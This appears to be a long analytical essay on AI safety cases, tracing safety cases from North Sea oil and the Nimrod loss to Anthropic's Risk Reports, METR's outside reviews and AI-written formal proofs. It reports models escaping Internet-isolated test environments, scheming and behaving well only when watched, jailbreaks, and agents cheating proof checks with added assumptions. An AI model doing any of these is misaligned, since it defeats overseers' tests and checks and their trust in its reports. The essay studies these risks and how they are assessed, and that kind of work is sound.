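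OpenAI's figures went in the opposite direction, although GPT-6 Astra's are also hard to interpret because its output in 89 per cent of runs described the results it was getting as fabricated. GPT-5.5's zero isn't very reassuring either, because its stated reasons for stopping short of an attack were mostly practical obstacles, which a more capable successor may be able to overcome.

Fixes to a model's environment are easier to check than fixes to the model itself. Anthropic believes its own four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the Internet as intended. An engineer can confirm that a connection is closed without having to work out whether the model knows it is being tested. Closing the connection works for a test, but many of the products AI companies sell need Internet access.

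## Have safety cases made other industries safer?

Safety cases have probably made British oil platforms safer, but nobody has measured by how much, and a carelessly prepared one failed to identify the danger that destroyed a military aircraft. Feakins and colleagues point out that the main proposals for AI safety cases rest on how other industries have used them, so it matters how well they worked there.

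### From a list of hazards to an argument

Engineers start by listing hazards, or situations that could lead to harm. For a hospital drug pump, these might include a motor that runs too fast and a nurse who types 50 instead of 5.0. The engineers estimate how likely and how serious each hazard is and choose ways to control it. In the safety case, they then argue from evidence that these controls are good enough.

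Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which calls claims "goals" and pieces of evidence "solutions". Here is an invented example for the pump:

```
Goal 1: The pump is acceptably safe for giving painkillers to adults
        (context: fewer than one fatal overdose per million uses)
   |
Strategy: deal with each hazard that could cause an overdose
   |
   +-- Goal 2: The motor never pushes out more than the dose set
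   |      Solution: 10,000 test infusions, none over the dose set
   |
   +-- Goal 3: Nurses don't set a fatal dose by mistake
          Solution: 30 nurses each set 20 doses, none of them fatal
```

A good reviewer would first ask whether there is enough evidence. If 10,000 infusions produce no overdose, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Showing a rate below one in a million by testing alone would take about three million infusions without an overdose. The nurses set 600 doses, which supports an error rate below about 1 in 200.

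The reviewer might also doubt that conditions in the trial resemble those on a ward. Nurses in a trial know that someone is watching, and they aren't ten hours into a night shift.

The argument's most damaging omission is gravity. If the pump hangs above the patient and the syringe is loose, gravity can empty the syringe into the patient. Goals 2 and 3 would still be true, because the motor worked correctly and the nurse did their job, but Goal 1 would be false.

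*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces GSN and a similar notation to 1990s research that drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal argument. The nuclear industry had been writing safety cases since the 1950s, decades before these diagrams existed.

### From obeying rules to making a case

Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear sites in 1965. In 1972 the Robens inquiry into safety at work concluded that obeying regulations did not make a workplace safe. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) explains that the inquiry wanted operators to "make a case", with evidence, that their systems were safe.

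The offshore oil industry also adopted safety cases after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a large North Sea production platform, on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that every operator should have to submit a safety case for each installation. The rule took effect in 1993, and from the end of November 1995 nobody could legally run an installation in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator, had accepted its case.

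A prescriptive rule specifies a precaution. In 1989, for example, the government required emergency shutdown valves on offshore pipelines. An operator could fit the valves without asking what else might go wrong on that platform. Under the 1992 regulations, the operator had to find the major hazards itself and show that it would reduce the risks as far as was "reasonably practicable". In British law, this means an operator can refuse a further precaution only if the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

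Peter Wilkinson, who regulated offshore oil for HSE in the 1990s, defends this change in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He argues that detailed rules can work for American nuclear submarines because one organisation runs a few similar classes of boat. Oil installations range from drilling rigs to floating production ships, and their technology changed faster than anyone could write rules for it. Britain nevertheless kept some prescriptive rules, as Cullen wanted.

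By March 1995, HSE's reviewers had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before their safety cases could be accepted, and another 575 that might prevent acceptance. Operators responded with new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes, among other changes.

The European Union extended its requirement for safety cases to all its offshore waters in 2013, after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico. Standards for railway systems and cars also require safety cases, according to *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015).

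### Did the North Sea get safer?

The most detailed early evidence is in HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). HSE took 13 safety cases that estimated the risk of death before and after planned improvements. Expected deaths on those installations fell by about 70 per cent, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction.

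These were forecasts by the operators and their contractors, and they look much too high. The 13 installations had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce. If they were typical, the whole industry should have expected about 50 deaths a year before the improvements and 15 afterwards. Oil and Gas Advancement reports eight deaths in the ten years to 2014/15, excluding helicopter crashes. Luck may explain part of the difference, because the forecasts included rare disasters, and the sample may not have been typical. HSE thought many of the errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, which is plausible but doesn't show what caused the improvement.

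Operators had several other reasons to improve. They had already fitted the shutdown valves, and some were rebuilding old platforms for commercial reasons. Of 21 companies surveyed for HSE, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten mainly credited Cullen's report. Some had also acted early because they knew the regulations were coming. By the end of 1995 the industry had spent £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion complying with them, roughly half its total spending in response to Piper Alpha and the inquiry.

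British waters have not had another disaster like Piper Alpha, but this is weaker evidence for safety cases than it seems. Even if safety had not improved and such disasters happened once every 20 years on average, the chance of none in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026 would be about 19 per cent (e^(−33/20)).

Oil and gas leaks are common enough to count. The industry body Offshore Energies UK (OEUK) reported in *Health & Safety* that 2024 was the fifth year running without a major leak. The quarterly counts in OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) add up to 92 leaks of all sizes in 2024 and 67 in 2025, none classed as major. OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) lists a major leak in February 2026, of 500 kilograms of hydraulic oil, on Piper Alpha's replacement, Piper B. The quarterly figures are provisional. The safety case rules hardly changed over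 this period, so something else must explain most of the variation. Wilkinson notes that the official series he cites begins only in the late 1990s, after the rules took effect, so it can't be used to compare leaks before and after them either.

An accepted safety case also doesn't guarantee that people follow it. According to the training company Astutis, HSE's inspectors rated 30 per cent of the topics they assessed offshore in 2024 as poor or worse, in a year with no deaths. In December 2025, HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* reported that inspectors were still finding serious failings in how operators isolate equipment before working on it.

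### What the reviews found

Habli and colleagues work on safety cases themselves, yet they call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". The main review of their effectiveness, from 2017, relied on interviews and on a literature with very little systematic research. Better evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no company will build the same system twice to compare methods. Habli and colleagues add that the money spent on safety cases might do more good elsewhere, such as in following detailed standards written for one industry.

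A 2003 literature review for HSE, which Wilkinson quotes, found "good support" for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. The review found mixed opinions on whether safety culture had improved, and a few companies said the cost might make it uneconomic to stay in business. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Practitioners can tell whether writing a case made them notice a hazard, but they can't easily judge whether it prevented a rare disaster.

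### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system and that the crew could not reach.

BAE Systems wrote most of the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Parallel Project Training, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

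Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his findings, published in 2009. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he said 40 per cent of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods knew the document existed.

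Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, because a competent one would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended that the armed forces write short ones themselves, with help from crews and mechanics, and call them "risk cases". According to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but Feakins and colleagues report that it later rejected risk cases.

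Civilian safety cases had the same problem. Cullen had heard similar complaints about outside consultants and box-ticking in 2001, while investigating a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. Thompson and Taylor, who are safety consultants, describe offshore safety cases of more than 800 pages. The number of regulations grew from 17 to 41 between 1992 and 2015, and a safety case has to cover things like showers and washbasins. Thompson and Taylor suggest a separate "light" version that platform workers could use.

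### Does arguing for safety make people overconfident?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is the problem. She advised the US commission on Deepwater Horizon and then argued against requiring safety cases in the United States, notably in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). In her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she says that people can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, whether or not it is. Because of confirmation bias, engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that agrees with them and explain away the rest.

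Leveson wants engineers to look for ways the system could become dangerous. Her team used such a method on an American missile defence system and found so many ways it could launch by accident that the military delayed testing and deployment for six months. In many of them, every component worked as intended. This is good evidence that this kind of search can find dangers, though no safety case team analysed the same system for comparison.

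Leveson also wrote, in a mailing-list message headed *NYTimes* (Leveson, 2014), that engineers who must follow a specific process are not subject to confirmation bias. That seems too strong, because the Nimrod team had a process to follow, and complacent engineers can also search for hazards without making a real effort to find them.

Defenders of safety cases have three main replies:

- **Independent review.** Wilkinson agrees that bias is a danger and says this is why British and Australian regulators challenge each case so hard. HSE's 588 serious objections support him. But QinetiQ's involvement didn't save the Nimrod, so a reviewer must be willing and able to say no.
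- **Recorded doubts.** Haddon-Cave shared the view of two York researchers that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and should show where more work is needed. Some researchers go further and calculate how confident a reader should be. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that the results can be trusted.
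- **Updating.** Engineers are supposed to revise the case as the system changes. If the Nimrod's had taken proper account of ageing and past fuel leaks, it would have been harder to assume that the aircraft was safe. Offshore, though, Thompson and Taylor say that acceptance lasts for the installation's whole life, and that afterwards the regulator can comment only on material changes or failures to comply.

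These replies answer much of Leveson's criticism when a capable regulator reads the safety case. They are much weaker when the author chooses the reviewer or nobody outside the company sees the safety case.

### Would anyone do it without a rule?

Operators in British nuclear power and offshore oil have fully adopted safety cases, and a lasting rule requires them to keep using them. The documents are often bloated, but the changes operators made after HSE objected show that the safety cases had a practical effect. The Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case but did not benefit from it.

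Some companies have gone beyond what the law requires. Three large oil companies told HSE's researchers that they had applied the approach worldwide, and Zotov says some aviation operators use safety cases voluntarily. But the oil companies had learned the method because Britain required it, and some firms that used it abroad kept only the essential elements, with less detail than in the UK.

The car industry comes closest to adopting safety cases without a legal requirement. ISO 26262, which calls for them, is an industry standard, not a law, but carmakers commonly insist that their suppliers follow it.

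## Have AI companies adopted safety cases?

AI companies have adopted only a lighter form of safety case. Anthropic came closest to promising a demanding one, but dropped the promise in February 2026. It now publishes Risk Reports, in which it estimates how dangerous its models are without having to show that they are safe enough.

### What a developer would have to argue

Two papers brought the method to advanced AI in 2024. Buhl and colleagues described what a safety case should contain, and Clymer and colleagues worked out what a developer could argue in one. The developer could argue any of four things:

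- The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- It could, but safeguards such as monitoring would stop it.
- It could get past the safeguards, but it wouldn't try.
- Other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge it to be safe.

For a weak model, the developer needs only the inability argument and can support it by testing what the model can do. As models improve, the developer has to rely on arguments further down the list, which are harder to support with evidence. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would pass the same tests as a trustworthy one, so the low attack rates of the newer Claude models don't establish that they are trustworthy.

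The UK AI Security Institute began researching safety cases in 2024. Its researchers sketched an argument that a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks, and a safety case based on safeguards.

Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned safety cases in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely, Anthropic would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic also called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks acceptable. Many people took this to mean that it would pause if it couldn't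 make its models safe enough. But a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

### A forecast of failure

In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, predicted that companies would probably not make "high-assurance" safety cases for very powerful AI. He meant structured, auditable arguments that a system is very unlikely to lead to an existential catastrophe. As a rough standard, he suggested a total risk below 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime. He gave companies a less than 20 per cent chance of succeeding in making such cases if AI that outperforms top human experts arrived within four years.

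One of Greenblatt's two main technical reasons was the risk of theft. A developer can't control a stolen model, so it would have to protect the model from the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He thought no company was likely to manage this in time, especially without crippling its productivity.

The other was scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Greenblatt gave about a 15 per cent chance that the evidence would be favourable enough to lower his estimate of scheming to around 3 per cent. The company would still need to cut the risk about twelvefold. Safeguards might achieve most of that reduction, but he thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that even a tenfold cut would be infeasible. If those two judgements are independent, the chance of getting down to 0.3 per cent this way is 0.15 × 0.6, or 9 per cent, and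 the company would still have to deal with theft.

Earlier AI systems might speed up the safety work. Greenblatt calculated that, on optimistic assumptions, they could add the equivalent of six years of research. But five of those years would come from systems that made research ten times faster, and a company would first need to show that those systems weren't sabotaging the work.

These percentages are one person's judgements, and small changes to them would change the result. The rest of his argument depends less on them. A company that couldn't make the safety case would have to stop for years while its rivals continued, and he expected no company to do that by choice. He didn't think the more careful companies should stop, because they could use their models to reduce the danger from other companies' models. He also noticed that no company had taken the simple step of explaining exactly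 when it would pause and asking its employees to hold it to that.

Greenblatt also worried about "epistemic effects", meaning how writing a safety case affects the writer's judgement. Leveson made a similar complaint, that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will find a way to do it. Greenblatt preferred plain risk analysis, and wanted researchers to concentrate on tests that could produce clear evidence of danger. A test that might support a safety case is much less useful if a bad result wouldn't change anyone's plans.

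Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case avoids this bias because engineers collect evidence about risks throughout development, instead of arguing for a finished product. That would help, but the Nimrod team also had evidence to collect and mostly assumed the aircraft was safe. Clymer and colleagues had proposed a more direct remedy, in which reviewers would read the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the British defence ministry rejected risk cases, and that these were meant to replace safety cases. But the ministry rejected a different kind of document with the same name, so its decision is weak evidence about whether opposing arguments would reduce bias.

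### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy. Williams and Freund, who are researchers at the think tank GovAI, compare it with the earlier versions:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable | It no longer implies this |
| Argument for safety | An "affirmative case" when a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A "strong argument" at a higher threshold, recommended for the whole industry |
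| Protection from theft by states | Part of Anthropic's own plan for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Specified for two levels beyond current models | Specified only for the next level |
| Public assessment | Mostly reports on individual models | A Risk Report on all relevant models every three to six months |
| Plans | Broad standards, with little on how to reach them | A "roadmap" of specific goals that are not binding |

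Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to try seriously to match any competitor's better protections if they had a similar cost. In the new version, it still held that every developer should write a safety case, but it would not commit to writing one if other developers did not.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop this kind of policy in 2023, led the revision and had been pushing for it for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach levels at which the old policy required protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without a pause or something close to one. Staff could either attempt projects that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline never came.

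The unreachable target also made honest risk assessment harder. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable judgment, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

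His third reason was that a company may be unable to show either that a risk is low or that it is high. Suppose a company calls a risk low only if it is below 1 per cent, and governments will act only if it is above 20 per cent. If the evidence supports anything from 0.5 to 10 per cent, the company can't call its model safe and can't persuade anyone else to stop. Anthropic had been in roughly this position since May 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models were of little use to novices trying to make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

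A pause in that gap would be expensive and might convince nobody, so this is a serious objection to an automatic pause. It is a weaker objection to writing a safety case, because a regulator could decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. Britain's offshore regulator did so by putting the burden of proof on the operator.

### Where a strict target worked

Karnofsky also described a success for the old policy. The policy required Anthropic to make its models highly resistant to jailbreaks on a few dangerous subjects, mainly chemical and biological weapons. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving help it is supposed to refuse.

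Researchers could build the filters, but other teams had to put them into the company's products and make them run cheaply. Someone also had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and make sure that other companies selling access to the models used the same filters. Most of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have reached the same level of resistance without a public goal that its leaders clearly supported. He is less sure that the goal deserved so much effort.

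The company also wrote a report, quite close to a safety case, explaining why it believed the new safeguards met its standard. Afterwards, when someone suggested weakening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next edition. This is some of the best evidence that a written argument can affect decisions inside an AI company, although it comes from someone who worked on the report.

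Karnofsky concluded that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The strictest level for aircraft software was similar, since it is expensive but experienced companies know how to reach it. By contrast, nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model isn't scheming.

However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on those conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the filters, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026. So for eleven months, a public commitment, a written justification and the attention of senior staff failed to reveal that a safeguard was off.

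### How a Risk Report differs from a safety case

A Risk Report can look a lot like a safety case. In the section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend), Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes eight numbered claims, some with supporting claims beneath them, and then lists the argument's limitations. The claims include these:

- Models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide.
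- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment exists, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

The main difference is that in a safety case the developer must show that the risk is below a limit, while in a Risk Report Anthropic describes the risk, whatever it is, and explains why it went ahead. Anthropic could in principle report an unacceptable risk and release the model anyway.

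Without a limit on acceptable risk, a reviewer can't say whether an argument that relies on words such as "very unlikely" is good enough. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2 per cent chance of undetected misalignment, and "somewhat likely" means a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic would contain it. The chance of undetected misalignment that Anthropic fails to contain would then be 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent, which is more than three times Greenblatt's limit for a company's whole lifetime. The risk of catastrophe could be much lower, because a misaligned model might not be capable of causing one or might never try.

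Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, and included that review. Claude may well find mistakes in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence that Claude can be trusted.

Risk Reports may have made it easier to publish bad news, and Anthropic at least has published some. In August it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in its filters and an unreleased model that it was using internally. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had expected little from these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he admits that he was wrong and that Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to. He is assuming that Anthropic hasn't left out the worst of it, which an outside reviewer is supposed to check.

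### What outside reviewers have found

Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the public version. Anthropic has invited reviews before they were required. Most have come from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced models and worked with Karnofsky on the original idea for these policies.

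In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and expected Anthropic to update the public version. In May, METR (2026) gave a tougher review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

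METR's review came about three months after Anthropic published the report. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR judged whether the conclusion was true separately from whether the report's argument for it was sound, as a good safety case review should.

METR's access has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal copy of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

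METR saw much more for the next review. Between 12 August and 29 October, it received test scores for unreleased models and data on how Anthropic trains them, and it interviewed researchers. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

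METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because, under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, research counts as dramatically accelerated when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Karnofsky had warned that thresholds put pressure on the people who measure against them, and some of that pressure may remain even though the pause has been removed.

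In METR's separate report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had before October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, compared the report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold already. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

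Anthropic's old policy required it to make an affirmative case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Under version 3.0, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap when a model reaches the research threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's work either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern, and possibly a safety concern too, but the redactions leave the public trusting METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

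### Reviewers without the power to refuse

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team much the same access to its systems as its own risk staff have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says that the team has six people and that Anthropic doesn't pay METR. It also says that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information.

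Anthropic has a second arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also makes money by helping clients deploy AI, so it has more reason than METR to stay on good terms with the companies it evaluates.

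Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks. But bank examiners have government authority, and HSE could stop an operator from running an oil platform, while METR can only publish its disagreement. Anthropic also chooses which outside assessors get access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing in September 2026, the same month it promised stronger outside assessment.

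Other companies have gone less far in public. Google DeepMind's framework gives safety cases the clearest role. In the September 2025 version, the company promised to review a safety case before it publicly launches a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels, and before some large internal deployments. The company reviews these cases itself, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a review was thorough.

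In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the equivalent is a pair of internal reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, which a group of OpenAI staff reviews. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, much as Anthropic had in its footnote. Chief executive Sam Altman praised the idea of stationing evaluators inside AI companies, but by 19 October 2026 OpenAI had not announced a plan to do so.

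Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used internally by their developers might escape control. But Williams and Freund wrote in March that Anthropic was the only leading company systematically publishing its reasons for going ahead with a model, which it does in its Risk Reports.

### A lighter method, a retreat, or something else?

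Karnofsky presents version 3.0 as a sensible lighter method. He expects companies to compete over the quality of the reports they publish, and thinks governments can more easily require a practice that companies already follow. Amazon's engineers made a similar choice when they gave up proof and kept the specification, but they could count the bugs that their lighter checks caught. Anthropic has no comparable count of dangers averted, and it isn't clear that any Risk Report has yet changed a decision to release a model.

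The change can also fairly be called a retreat under competition, since Anthropic gives competition as its main reason. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead. This is the familiar problem of a company that pays for safety while others get most of the benefit. Williams and Freund think that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own promises without publishing anything like a Risk Report in return. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion, which makes a long voluntary pause seem even less likely.

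Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to accept it because they thought being honest was better than retaining a promise the company wouldn't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If they were right, the February 2026 update weakened the policy less than it seemed to, because Anthropic was unlikely to follow the strict version anyway. The change is still what we would expect from Greenblatt's argument. His forecast remains open until early 2029.

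Feakins and colleagues would probably say that both descriptions assume too much, because AI safety cases never followed established safety-case practice. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it passed its tests. They also criticize a published sketch in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They object to another proposal, which would give the first stage of training its own safety case, because decisions at one stage can create dangers at the next.

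Their criticism is mostly of published research, so it doesn't show how carefully companies design their models in private. Risk Reports are closer to established practice than the research sketches were in that Anthropic revises them at least twice a year and includes some models it uses only internally, but they are further from it because they have no standard to meet.

Feakins and colleagues' remedy, a safety case that covers the model's whole life, would also make the method heavier, because people who understood the argument would need a say in how the model was built. That might well produce safer models, but Anthropic had promised much less and dropped part of that promise before it was due.

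## Will formal verification be used to make AI safe?

AI companies will probably prove that parts of the software around their models are correct, because AI has made proofs much easier to write. Easier proofs don't solve the separate problem of proving that a model itself behaves safely, since nobody knows how to state most kinds of safe behaviour in mathematics.

Suppose a company wants to keep an AI agent off the Internet during a test. It could try to prove that the test environment never passes a message to the outside, which is a claim about ordinary software that engineers know how to write down. It could instead try to prove that the agent would never attempt to get out, whatever text it reads, but somebody would first have to define an "attempt", and the proof would have to cover what a network of billions of numbers does with every possible input.

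### Why proof might stop being expensive

The computer scientist Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering by making proofs far cheaper. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like the one for the seL4 kernel. AI models were already getting good at writing such proofs, and although experts still had to guide them, he expected full automation within a few years.

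AI also increases the need for proof, because it writes code faster than people can review it. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than read the code himself. Proof suits AI models unusually well, because a mistaken proof does little harm. A proof assistant provides a filter that people don't have when they review ordinary code. If a model writes 99 nonsensical proofs, the assistant rejects all of them, and the model can try again.

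Alastair Donaldson of Imperial College London worked on formal methods for 12 years, then moved to fuzzing (testing a program with huge numbers of random inputs) because it found real bugs in very large systems. Donaldson (2026) now thinks formal methods may scale after all, and considers the models of late 2025 a step change in writing proofs. He also expects AI to repair proofs when programmers change the code, which would greatly weaken De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's complaint that verifying a modified program is as hard as verifying the original. He is less hopeful about tools that search through every state a program can reach, because a more capable model doesn't reduce the number of states.

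### How good are AI's proofs?

The most impressive results are in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI had formalized the proof in Lean a day later. So AI can now produce long formal proofs of very hard theorems quickly. This is weaker evidence about software, because mathematicians had agreed on what the conjecture meant decades earlier, and few programs have such a clear specification.

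AI systems had only modest success at verifying software until recently. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that earlier systems proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems they attempted, and that those theorems mostly didn't involve programs in which several processes share memory. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a theorem from seL4 that existing models couldn't prove, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof assistant.

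*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), released in August 2026, is a much harder test. It turns 43 real software projects into Lean exercises with 2,705 specifications in total. AI agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on its highest setting, finished 27 projects, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight. Every agent failed on ten of the projects, even in an easier version where the agents only had to write proofs. Both companies have since released stronger models, so AI can probably do better now.

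GPT-5.5 proved 87 per cent of the individual specifications, much better than its score on whole projects. The specifications it missed tended to depend on the same few facts about how the whole program behaves. An agent has to discover such a fact, prove it once and reuse it in many other proofs. The successful agents did this, and supporting theorems they had devised themselves made up about 70 per cent of a typical successful proof.

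Two details complicate Kleppmann's point that a model's mistakes are harmless. Agents sometimes tried to get a proof accepted by adding assumptions or using other tricks, so Ye and colleagues needed extra checks to catch cheating. In five runs, an agent also replaced a fast algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to verify. The new code was correct, and the substitution was legitimate because the specifications had no speed requirement.

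Verified code written by AI can also hold up in use. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), AI agents built an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and proved its core correct in the proof assistant Rocq. The interpreter then processed 98.2 million random inputs over 12 hours without crashing. There was no unproved version for comparison, so it's hard to say how much the proofs contributed.

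### One person and five agents

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what formal verification now takes. Jason Hickey, who built formal reasoning systems at Caltech earlier in his career, spent five weeks directing five AI agents on consumer subscriptions. They produced a verified compiler, a small operating program, a processor design and more than 320,000 lines of Lean, mostly mathematics. Hickey read none of the proofs and spent his time deciding what the agents should prove and how to design the system.

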